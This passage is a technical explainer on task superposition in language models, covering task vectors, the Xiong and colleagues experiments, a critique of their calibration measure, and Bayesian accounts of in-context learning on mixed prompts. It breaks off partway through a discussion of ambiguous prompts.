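# Task superposition: several candidate tasks active in one forward pass of a language model

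## Tasks, forward passes and three accounts of an unexpected answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Suppose the text is "France -> Paris, Japan -> Japanese, Peru -> P, Egypt -> Cairo, Brazil -> Portuguese, Kenya -> K, Italy ->". It pairs some countries with their capital, some with their main language and some with their first letter, so "Rome", "Italian" and "I" are all reasonable continuations. A model can put a substantial share of its probability on more than one of these answers at the same time. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) called this task superposition in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. One of their prompts is similar to the example above, but pairs countries with their capital, their continent or their own name in uppercase.

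A task here is a rule that maps a query to an answer, such as a country to its capital. The query is the last item in the prompt, which has no answer yet, in this case Italy. The line about Italy is a mixed prompt because its examples come from different tasks and each example fits only one. In an ambiguous prompt, every example fits two or more tasks.

Given "Apple -> Red, Lime -> Green, Corn ->", a language model can answer "Yellow" from the two examples, without having to be trained on such lines. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model performs a new task using examples in the prompt, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. The examples affect the answer only as input to the computation that produces it.

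### From the prompt to a printed token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. One run of the model over the prompt is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Almost all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the parts of one. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then

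$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + (\text{attention output}) + (\text{feed-forward output}).$$

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing of its own. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. The stream has many dimensions (4,096 numbers per position in LLaMA 7B, a small open model), and different layers can use different directions in it without disturbing one another. The vector at one position can therefore hold information about several tasks.

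At the last position, which in the example is the arrow after "Italy", the final vector meets one more matrix, the unembedding. The product is a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the logits are 5 for "Rome", 4 for "Italian" and 3 for "I", and every other token scores low enough to ignore. The exponentials are about 148, 55 and 20, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, and a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

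The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is a sum of contributions, one from every attention head and feed-forward block. Ferrando and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, to get this result. One head can therefore raise "Rome" while another raises "Italian" in the same pass, and the softmax receives only the totals.

The forward pass ends with a probability for each possible next token. A separate procedure, the sampler, then picks one. If it always takes the most probable token, the example always yields "Rome". If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, about one run in four yields "Italian". The network's computation is the same either way. The chosen token is added to the prompt, and the next forward pass begins.

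For answers longer than one token, Xiong and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. This gives "one hundred and seventy-four" a single probability that can be compared with that of "174". A single pass over the prompt provides only the first factor in that product. The later factors describe what the model would do after it had begun that answer. Much of the work on internal task representations uses only one-token answers, either to avoid this complication or for convenience.

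### Task vectors and function vectors

If examples in a prompt can specify a task, something inside the network presumably carries that specification to where the answer is computed. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for it in the residual stream at the final arrow. They conjectured that the layers up to some layer $L$ compress the examples into a vector $\theta$, and that the layers after $L$ apply $\theta$ to the query.

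An ordinary forward pass does not separate these stages. The early layers have access to the query, so the vector at the arrow might contain facts about Italy as well as the task. The later layers have access to the examples, so they might use those instead of $\theta$. To keep information about the real query out of the vector, Hendel and colleagues ended the example prompt with a dummy query ("Plum" where the real query was "Corn") and recorded the vector at the arrow after layer $L$. To keep the later layers from using the examples, they started a new forward pass on a prompt that held only the real query and an arrow. When that pass reached layer $L$, they overwrote the vector at the arrow with the recorded one and let the remaining layers run.

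On the country-to-capital task, LLaMA 13B was right 17% of the time with the bare query, 86% with examples in the prompt, and 84% with the inserted vector and no examples. On average over 18 tasks and seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, insertion kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy that examples gave, against 10–20% for the bare query. Insertion failed in some cases. For example, Pythia 2.8B, the smallest of the seven, translated English into Spanish correctly 76% of the time from examples but only 26% from the vector.

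The vector can also be partly read as words. When Hendel and colleagues projected the country-to-capital vector from LLaMA 13B onto the model's output vocabulary, the top ten tokens included "Paris", "capital", "cities" and "Madrid".

Hendel and colleagues then inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that held examples of another. When the examples paired each letter with the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for converting letters to upper case, the model gave the upper-case letter 77% of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. An inserted vector can therefore override the examples in the prompt, at least for simple tasks with one-token answers. They scored these runs only on the inserted task, so the results don't show how much probability stayed on the answer that fit the examples.

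A function vector serves the same purpose, but Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built it from the outputs of selected attention heads, whereas Hendel and colleagues used the whole residual stream. They recorded each head's average output over prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers among the examples in the prompts, put one head's average output back in, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs for that task, and Todd and colleagues add it to the residual stream instead of overwriting what is there. Averaged over six tasks, adding it raised GPT-J's accuracy on bare queries from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual-stream vector raised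 it only to 9.5%, which suggests that most of what the stream holds at that point is not about the task.

Researchers use the terms "function vector" and "task vector" inconsistently. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) credits both teams with discovering function vectors, and an older line of work uses "task vector" for a direction in a model's weights. Here, "task vector" always means an activation that is taken from prompts with examples of a single task and makes the model do that task when inserted into another prompt. This definition includes function vectors.

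Despite the accuracy figures, it is not settled how much such a vector explains. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), an inserted vector has about the same effect as one representative example, and how the vectors form and encode a task remains poorly understood. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that the identity of the task is readable from the activations throughout the prompt, while vectors that transfer the task to another run appear only at certain tokens. Reading a task from an activation therefore does not show that the activation makes the model do the task. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, point out that different methods of extracting task vectors have sometimes led to contradictory results.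 They define a task vector as the average internal state for one task after a long run of evidence, minus the average over all tasks. For now, a finding about task vectors can be assumed to hold only for vectors extracted by the same method.

### Two meanings of "superposition"

Neural network researchers were already using the word "superposition" before Xiong and colleagues adopted it. In feature superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is a country name". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When features were often present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged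 like the corners of a pentagon. This causes interference, because an active feature also looks like a faint activation of its neighbours.

In task superposition, the output of a single forward pass gives substantial probability to the answers of several tasks. Xiong and colleagues distinguish it from feature superposition by scale, describing feature superposition as microscopic and task superposition as macroscopic. A sharper difference is that feature superposition concerns the number of directions a network has to fit into its space and works well only when few features are active at once, whereas task superposition requires several tasks to be active at once. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, three tasks could each have their own direction without crowding, and the model could still divide its probability among "Rome", "Italian" and "I".

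Researchers do sometimes conflate the two meanings in print. Yan and colleagues describe internal states that are weighted averages of task vectors, and they present this as a formal version of the superposition principle that they credit to Elhage and colleagues. But *Toy Models of Superposition* treats a sum of several active directions as a feature of any linear representation, and uses "superposition" only when there are also more directions than the space has dimensions. A weighted average of three task vectors is linear in this sense, but that does not by itself make it superposition.

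For the output, Xiong and colleagues offer a simple picture, which they themselves call an over-simplification:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{tasks}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt}) \; P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The last factor gives each task a weight, and the weights sum to one. If each task allows exactly one answer and no two tasks share an answer, each answer's probability equals the weight of its task. In the made-up case above, the country-to-capital task would have a weight of 0.67 and the country-to-language task 0.24. The formula describes only the output, and the network may or may not contain anything that corresponds to the weights.

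### Told to give the language, the model gives the capital

Suppose the prompt now begins with the instruction "Give the main language of each country", followed by the same mixed examples, and the model prints "Rome". Rome is the capital of Italy, but the instruction asked for the country's main language. Cases where a model doesn't do what it was told matter well beyond geography, and people explain them in quite different ways. A single answer of "Rome" is compatible with at least three accounts of what happened between the prompt and the answer.

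According to the single-task inference account, the network infers one task during the forward pass and then performs it. In this case, it inferred the wrong task, country to capital, and the later layers performed that task correctly.

On the account of competing drives, one process in the network made "Italian" more likely, in line with the instruction, while a separate process made "Rome" more likely. The model answered "Rome" because the second process had the stronger effect.

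On the unresolved mixture account, both tasks kept weight until the end of the forward pass, and the model selected neither. It gave substantial probability to both "Rome" and "Italian". The sampler then drew "Rome", but it could have drawn "Italian" from the same probabilities.

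## Output probability spread over several tasks

The unresolved mixture account requires that language models sometimes finish a forward pass with substantial probability on the answers to several tasks. Xiong and colleagues measured how often this happens and how evenly the probability is spread. They tested OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 and two models with public weights, Meta's Llama-3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 72B (70B means 70 billion weights). They used four sets of three or four tasks. For each set, they wrote 100 prompts, each with 20 examples per task in random order followed by a query, and recorded the probability of each task's correct answer.

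In one set, all the tasks were addition, but the answer came in digits, in English, in French or in Spanish. The examples included "11+26->37", "33+13->quarante-six" and "30+25->fifty-five". For the query "91+83->", the probabilities were:

| Task | Correct answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 174 | 0.52 |
| English | one hundred and seventy-four | 0.13 |
| French | cent soixante-quatorze | 0.11 |
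| Spanish | ciento setenta y cuatro | 0.22 |

The probabilities of the correct answers add up to 0.98, which leaves 0.02 for all other continuations, including every wrong sum. The model therefore concentrated its probability on correct answers rather than spreading it thinly over the vocabulary.

### The probability of a long answer

Most of these answers are several tokens long, so their probabilities in the table are products over tokens. For a prompt $I$ and an answer made of the tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, Xiong and colleagues calculate

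$$P(\text{answer} \mid I) = P(u_1 \mid I) \prod_{j=2}^{N} P(u_j \mid I, u_1, \dots, u_{j-1}).$$

Researchers calculate the probability of an answer without random sampling. They supply the answer one token at a time and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. For example, if "one" has a probability of 0.14 as the first token, "hundred" has 0.97 after "one", and the remaining tokens together have 0.96, the answer has a probability of 0.14 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.13.

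An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so the first token must be at least as probable as the whole answer. If the four answers begin with different tokens, the figures in the table are therefore lower limits on the probabilities that the first forward pass gave to those tokens, and the probability was already spread over the four answers before the model generated anything.

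That reasoning fails when answers share a first token. Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split numbers into single digits, so "22", "23" and "24" all begin with the token "2" and the first pass doesn't give them separate probabilities. The calculation also requires an exact match. "One hundred seventy-four", without the "and", is a correct answer to 91 + 83, but its probability doesn't count towards the English task.

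### Uneven shares

The prompts had equal numbers of examples for each task, so a model that followed the proportions would have given each of the four addition answers a probability of 0.25. The answer in digits got about twice that, and the French answer got less than half of it. Xiong and colleagues found similar biases throughout, with each model biased towards particular tasks. In one of the four sets, two of the three or four tasks got almost no probability, which left only one or two with a substantial share. The degree of task superposition therefore varies greatly with the tasks, and giving each task the same number of examples is not enough to produce it.

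How much a spread can show also depends on how much the tasks have in common. The four addition tasks share the same sum and differ only in how to write it, so a model could add 91 and 83 once and be uncertain only about the language. Another set used examples of the form "91@83=", where the answer was the first number, the second number or their sum. These tasks have much less in common, because giving probability to "91", "83" and "174" together requires copying from two different places and also adding.

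An average over 100 prompts can also look evenly spread across tasks when no single forward pass is. This would happen if the model put all its probability on one task in each prompt, but the task varied between prompts, perhaps because of the order of the examples. The "91+83" case rules this out for one prompt, since all four probabilities come from that prompt.

In a smaller model, Llama-3 8B, Xiong and colleagues mixed examples of two tasks, such as copying the first number and copying the second, and varied the proportion of each. The probability of each answer moved with its task's share of the examples. This relationship was closer to linear than the one they got by inserting averaged task vectors. They also found task superposition in small models they had trained from scratch on one task at a time.

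A transformer can in principle weight each task's answer by exactly the fraction of examples that fit the task. Xiong and colleagues proved this by constructing a network's parameters by hand. Their network runs every candidate task on each example's input and compares the result with the answer given, recording 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It averages each task's scores over all the examples and uses that average as the weight on the task's answer to the query. With 20 examples for each of four tasks, every answer would get a weight of 0.25. But this proves only that such parameters exist, and training a model on ordinary text may never produce them.

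### Larger models

Xiong and colleagues compared Qwen-1.5 models from 0.5B to 14B parameters to find out whether the spread depends on model size. The prompts contained 60 examples, each a two-digit number, an arrow and a result. The six tasks were to repeat the number, negate it, add one, subtract one, double it and square it. For the query "23", the six answers are 23, −23, 24, 22, 46 and 529.

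The prompts combined examples of six tasks in three different mixes, with 100 prompts for each mix. In the even mix, each task had ten examples. In the second, the task of adding one had half the examples and the other five tasks had a tenth each. In the third, the tasks' shares alternated between a quarter and a twelfth.

Xiong and colleagues' first measure, $r$, is the number of tasks whose correct answers are among the model's $K$ most probable outputs, where $K$ is the number of tasks in the prompt. Here $K$ is six, so a perfect score is six. Larger models had higher average scores, except that the 4B model scored slightly below the 1.8B model in the second mix. The researchers conclude that larger models can solve more tasks in parallel.

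However, $r$ depends only on the ranking, so it can be high even when one task has nearly all the probability. A model that put 0.95 on "24" and 0.01 on each of the other five answers would score the full six, even though sampling would give "24" about 19 times in 20.

Arithmetic ability also affects the score. If the query is 47, a model has to compute 2209 to get credit for squaring. A small model might identify squaring as one of the tasks but compute the wrong number. Larger models are generally better at arithmetic, so some of the improvement in $r$ could come from that rather than from a change in how they divide probability among tasks.

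The second measure uses the probabilities themselves. Xiong and colleagues call a model calibrated when each task's share of the output matches its share of the examples. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $P_i$ is the probability of task $i$'s answer and $D_i$ is that task's share of the examples, the formula in the 2024 preprint is

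$$KL(P \,\|\, D) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{D_i}.$$

The 7B and 14B models had smaller divergences than the smallest models, and their divergences varied little across the three mixes. Xiong and colleagues took this to mean that larger models are better calibrated. The claim remains in the abstract of the version published in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

### What a divergence of 1.5 means

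One critic of the preprint argued that calibration was still poor, since the lowest divergence on the even mix was about 1.5. A larger model can be better calibrated than a smaller one and still give output probabilities that are far from the task proportions in the prompt.

The critic wrote the divergence the other way round, as $KL(D\,\|\,P)$, which changes how the tasks are weighted. $KL(P\,\|\,D)$ weights each task's term by the model's probability for that task, so a task with almost no probability contributes very little. The weights in $KL(D\,\|\,P)$ are the tasks' shares of the examples. On the even mix, every task therefore has equal weight, and a very low probability for just one of them can make the total large.

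The table gives both divergences for six ways of dividing probability among six tasks with equal numbers of examples. The first four rows are the critic's illustrations of a divergence near 1.5, and the last two are added for comparison. All values use natural logarithms.

| Probabilities of the six answers | KL(D‖P) | KL(P‖D) |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.33, three at 0.004 | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| One at 0.9, five at 0.02 | 1.49 | 1.31 |
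| Five at 0.19999, one at 0.00001 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 0.74, 0.2, 0.032, 0.016, 0.008, 0.004 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| One at 0.95, five at 0.01 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| 0.3, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the last row, one task gets three times as much probability as some others, but the divergence is still only 0.11. For the "91+83" prompt, which had four tasks, the divergence is about 0.2 in either direction. A divergence of 1.5 is far worse than both.

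If 1.5 is $KL(D\,\|\,P)$, very different models could produce it. In the first row, a model splits most of its probability evenly over three tasks and gives almost none to the other three. In the second, one task gets most of the probability. In the third, the model is almost perfectly balanced over five tasks and almost never gives the answer to the sixth. That could happen if the model could do every task except squaring. Task superposition would then be nearly complete for the other five, and the poor score would come from a failure of arithmetic.

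Wrong answers can also raise $KL(D\,\|\,P)$. In each row of the table, the probabilities of the six correct answers sum to 1. If those probabilities were equal but summed to only 0.22, with the rest on wrong answers, $KL(D\,\|\,P)$ calculated without rescaling would again be about 1.5. You therefore can't tell from this value alone whether a model favours some tasks or makes many mistakes.

If 1.5 is $KL(P\,\|\,D)$, as in the preprint's formula, the critic's conclusion becomes stronger. With six equally represented tasks, this divergence is at most the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.79, reached when one task has all the probability. A divergence of 1.5 requires one answer to have a probability of roughly 0.9 or more, as in the fifth row. None of the critic's four distributions is that lopsided. On this reading, the best-calibrated model in the test was close to doing one task.

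That is hard to reconcile with the preprint's description of the 7B and 14B values as small. The plotted numbers may follow the reverse formula or use base-2 logarithms. In base 2 the maximum is about 2.58, and a $KL(P\,\|\,D)$ of 1.5 is equivalent to an even split over about two of the six tasks, which is less extreme but still poor calibration.

The divergences are also averages over prompts. A model that put nearly all its probability on one task in each prompt, but not always the same task, would have a high divergence on every prompt, even if its pooled outputs matched the example proportions. A low average divergence would therefore suggest that probability is spread across tasks within single forward passes, but an average of 1.5 is too high to be good evidence of this. The evidence for task superposition comes mainly from prompts like "91+83", where several answers have substantial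 probability. The scaling test adds much less than the claim about calibration suggests.

### When only one task fits the query

In these experiments, every task applied equally well to the query. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where one task is right and the others are distractions. They asked whether models can combine two skills after seeing examples of each skill separately and a few examples of both together.

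In one of the nine combinations, an asterisk before two words means that the model should replace each word with its opposite, and a hash sign after them means that it should swap their order. "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand", and "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". When both symbols are present, the model should do both, so "* Eager Proud #" becomes "Humble Listless". The right answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". Only taking opposites would give "Poor Proud", and only swapping would give "Humble Rich".

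Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and two distilled DeepSeek models, and averaged the results over four shuffles of the examples in each prompt. More examples of the combined task improved accuracy on combined queries, but more examples of the separate skills usually lowered it. For Llama 13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each separate skill rose from 2 to 30. One of the DeepSeek models was less affected overall, because it had already reached its best accuracy on some of the easier combinations.

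The wrong answers were often correct answers to one of the simple tasks. Liu and colleagues counted how often the output matched each task as they added "opposites" examples. In the three models for which they plotted the result, answers that only took opposites became more common, while answers that only swapped and answers that did both became rarer. Adding combined examples had the reverse effect. They suggest that the models match the query to one task's examples, with a probability proportional to the number of those examples, and then perform only that task.

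Much of this matching seems to depend on the symbols. When Liu and colleagues replaced the asterisk and hash in the combined examples and the query with a pair of brackets, adding examples of the simple skills made little difference. When they replaced the words but kept the symbols, adding those examples still had an effect. So the number of examples matters mainly when the query looks like those examples, and a count of examples per task would be a poor predictor of the output in general.

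This supports Xiong and colleagues' finding that the balance of examples affects which task a model performs, using more models and a different kind of task. But Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of finished answers, which doesn't show how the probability was divided within a forward pass. Suppose that 40% of outputs only take opposites. The model might have put a probability of 0.4 on that answer for every query and left the choice to the sampler, which would be task superposition. Or it might have committed to taking opposites on 40% of the queries and to another task on the rest, which would be single-task inference that goes wrong on some queries. The count of outputs would be the same in both cases.

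### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Xiong and colleagues' experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Their largest models date from 2024 or earlier, so it's uncertain whether current models would divide their probability in the same way. The trend within Qwen-1.5 is a weak basis for prediction because both measures have problems and the trend covers models only up to 14B parameters.

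*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes prompts in which one example follows a different rule from the others. In one task, the model has to infer an arithmetic operation, such as addition, from the examples. A single corrupted example could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers speculate that the models encode both rules and sometimes fail to settle on the right one at the end. That would be consistent with an output that gives probability to both answers, but a model that had inferred only the wrong rule could also switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

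Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that the function vector from a prompt with several examples is close to a weighted sum of the vectors from the individual examples, which may explain why the number of examples matters. If the same is true when the examples come from different tasks, each example would add support for its own task, and the sum for a mixed prompt would include a contribution from every task.

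A model can also fail to spread its answers when the instructions explicitly ask it to. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), the prompt told models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When that probability was 0.45, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of 100 runs. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the prompt gave a written instruction instead of a mixture of examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro also generates reasoning before it answers, so its answer depends on much more than a single forward pass over the prompt. A proper replication of the earlier results would need mixed examples and next-token probabilities, which anyone can obtain from a model with public weights.

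## Uncertainty about one task, or belief in a mixed rule

A model can divide its probability between "Rome" and "Italian" for two reasons. The examples may not show which task the prompt is about, in which case the division reflects uncertainty about a single task. Or the examples may fit a mixed rule, such as "give the capital or the language, at random". Someone who was certain of that rule would still be unsure of the next answer.

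An ambiguous prompt gives reason to be uncertain about which single task applies. In "put -> put, spread -> spread, walk ->", both examples are consistent with copying and with the past tense, so "walk" and "walked" are both reasonable answers. Adding "go -> went" would rule out copying. In the mixed prompt "go -> went, sing -> sing, walk ->", however, neither task fits both examples. Adding more examples of both kinds makes it clearer that the list has no single task, and both answers remain reasonable.

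Uncertainty about one task and belief in a mixed rule could produce identical output probabilities. To tell them apart, we need to know what each would predict for a given set of examples, which we can work out using the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits the first Bayesian account to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, they assume that every training document has a hidden concept, which determines what tends to follow what. A short biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Given a prompt that states Einstein's and Gandhi's nationalities and then names Marie Curie, the model can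 use the same ability to answer "Polish".

The model's prediction is an average over the concepts that might be at work. If those concepts are separate tasks, this is the weighted sum over tasks that Xiong and colleagues later used as a simple picture of task superposition. In Xie and colleagues' account, the weights have an exact meaning. Each one is a task posterior, the probability of that task given the prompt, and by Bayes' rule

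$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{task}) \; P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{task}).$$

The first factor on the right, the prior, is the probability of the task before any examples, which depends on how common it was in the training text. The second, the likelihood, is the probability that the task would produce this prompt.

If each example is half as probable under a wrong task as under the right one, it halves the wrong task's relative weight, so ten examples cut that weight by a factor of 1,024. Xie and colleagues write the relative weight as $\exp(n\,r_n)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between the wrong task and the right one. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the weight goes to zero as $n$ grows, and nearly all of the posterior ends up on the task that the examples share. On this account, the posterior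 stays spread over several tasks only while the examples are too few or too ambiguous to distinguish the tasks.

The proof has to account for the difference between prompts and training text. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump in a prompt introduces an error. Xie and colleagues prove that the shared concept becomes the most probable one if the total evidence from each example's tokens is larger than these errors. They also trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on synthetic text with hidden concepts. Both learned in context, and their accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones.

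The theory assumes that all the examples in a prompt come from one concept in the family that generated the training text. An ambiguous prompt can satisfy this assumption, but a mixed prompt can do so only if the family includes mixed rules.

### Six examples against four

Suppose six examples in a prompt fit only task A, four fit only task B, and the two tasks were equally likely beforehand. A Bayesian learner's prediction depends on how it assumes the prompt was generated.

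One learner assumes that a single task governs the whole prompt, but that 1% of examples slip to the other task's answer. If the task is A, the six A-examples have a probability of 0.99 each and the four B-examples 0.01 each. If the task is B, these values are swapped. The odds in favour of A are therefore

$$\frac{0.99^6 \times 0.01^4}{0.99^4 \times 0.01^6} = 99^2 = 9801.$$

This gives task A a posterior of 0.9999. The next answer could also be a slip, so A's answer gets a probability of about 0.99. A lead of two examples nearly rules out task B, even though four examples fit it.

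Another learner assumes a fresh random draw of the task for each example, with A coming up at some unknown rate $q$. Before the first example, it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After six A-examples and four B-examples, the probability density of $q$ is proportional to $q^6(1-q)^4$. The mean of that distribution is the probability of A's answer:

$$\frac{6+1}{10+2} = \frac{7}{12} \approx 0.58.$$

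The table shows the probability of A's answer for other proportions. It also includes a one-task learner that expects far more slips.

| A-examples out of 10 | One task, 1% slips | One task, 35% slips | Fresh draw for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

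When a prompt contains five examples of each task, every learner assigns 0.50 to each task's answer. An even split therefore doesn't show whether a model is uncertain about one task or believes in a mixed rule. Only prompts with unequal proportions can distinguish the two.

A single unequal prompt may not be enough to tell these learners apart either. With six examples of one task and four of the other, the learner with an assumed slip rate of 35% gives the majority task a probability of 0.58, the same as the fresh-draw learner. But its probability can never go above 0.65, because the slip rate still applies when the task is certain. Distinguishing the learners requires the whole curve. If slips are rare, the curve jumps just past the midpoint under uncertainty about one task, but climbs steadily under a mixed rule.

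A Bayesian learner could also use the examples to compare both assumptions. The fresh-draw assumption gives this exact sequence of ten examples a probability of 1 in 2,310. A single task with 1% slips gives it a probability of about 5 in a billion, roughly 92,000 times smaller. A learner that began with odds of 10,000 to 1 against a mixed rule would end up favouring it by about nine to one. Whether Bayesian inference leads to a single task therefore depends on whether the learner's hypotheses include mixed rules, and on how many exceptions a single task can plausibly have.

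Most of the mixed prompts that Xiong and colleagues gave to large pretrained models had equal numbers of examples per task. These results can still help distinguish uncertainty about one task from belief in a mixed rule, because real tasks aren't perfectly symmetrical. Suppose task A gives B's answer by mistake 1.5% of the time, and task B gives A's answer by mistake 1% of the time. With 20 examples of each, this difference would give odds of about 3,000 to 1 for A. A one-task learner would therefore almost never produce moderate shares such as the 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22 on the "91+83" prompt. A mixed rule explains such shares more easily, although a model that gave each example much less weight than Bayes' rule requires could also produce them.

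### Models that never saw a mixed prompt

A pretrained model's training text is too large and varied for researchers to work out which predictions it justifies. Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch. One had 86 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each input was a string of eight different characters, and each of the eight tasks was to output the character at a different position. Every training prompt contained examples of only one task, picked at random.

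They then mixed examples of the second-character and sixth-character tasks in one prompt and varied the proportions. They did the same with another model, which had learned to add a fixed number from 0 to 9 to a two-digit number. Its test prompts mixed examples of adding 2 and adding 6.

When half of the examples came from each task, the two answers got a probability of roughly 0.5 each. The learners above agree only at this proportion, so the result can't distinguish them. Xiong and colleagues also describe the output as calibrated to the mix of examples as they varied it, but they state values only for the even split. If six A-examples in ten do give A's answer a probability near 0.6, the models weren't acting like a one-task learner that assumes slips are rare. Their training gave no evidence that slips were common. All the characters in a string were different, so each example fitted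 exactly one task, and no training prompt contained an exception.

But the models weren't trained on mixed rules either. A Bayesian learner whose prior matched their training would assign a mixed prompt zero likelihood under every task, so Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. The training data therefore don't determine what the models should do with a mixed prompt.

Averaging could explain why the output probabilities follow the proportions of the tasks in the prompt. A network could work out which task each example fits and then average over the examples, like the network that Xiong and colleagues constructed by hand. In a training prompt all the examples agree, so the average puts all the weight on the right task. A network that calculated a sharp posterior over the tasks would give the same answers on those prompts, so the training loss could not favour either method. The two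 methods differ only on mixed prompts. Averaging may be easier to learn because attention heads already compute weighted averages over earlier positions.

This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, a model's output can follow the proportions without the model having learned anything about mixed rules.

More varied training can produce something closer to a belief about rates. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a version of the urn problem from probability theory. Each urn holds balls of several types in fixed proportions. The model sees a sequence of balls drawn at random from one urn, each put back before the next draw, and has to predict the type of the next ball. The researchers varied the number of different urns in the training data.

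They compared the transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor considers only the urns from training and weights each by its posterior probability. The generalizing predictor starts by treating every possible mix of balls as equally likely. With two types of ball and a six-to-four record, the generalizing predictor gives the type drawn six times a probability of 7/12, the same as the fresh-draw learner above. The one-task learner with 1% slips corresponds to a memorizing predictor trained on only two urns, one with 99% A-balls and one with 99% B-balls.

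Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. For intermediate numbers of urns, longer training moved a model from generalizing towards memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex, and networks tend to learn simple solutions first. A weighted average of the two predictors, with only three fitted parameters, closely matched the transformers' outputs, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 on the urn problem. The account also worked well for linear regression and classification.

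On this account, Xiong and colleagues' small models should be closer to memorizing, because they were trained on only eight or ten tasks. But a memorizing predictor gives no prediction for a prompt that is impossible under every task it has memorized, and Wurgaft and colleagues modelled only sequences like those in training. Wurgaft and colleagues' results are more suggestive for large pretrained models. Ordinary text contains many lists with mixed contents, so a model could have learned from it that some lists follow a mixed rule, and at roughly what rates.

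### Prompts that fit two tasks

With ambiguous prompts, a single task can explain every example, and a good Bayesian learner should identify it as soon as the examples rule out the others. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* with AmbiBench, a benchmark of six tasks in three pairs. In each task, one feature of a sentence determines whether its label is X or Y, but every sentence also has the feature that matters in the paired task.

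Suppose "The researcher is in the museum" is labeled X and "The bear is in the meadow" is labeled Y. X could mean that the subject is human or that the location is indoors. The label of a third sentence, "The bear is in the museum", would distinguish these two rules. It would be X if the label depends on the location and Y if it depends on the subject.

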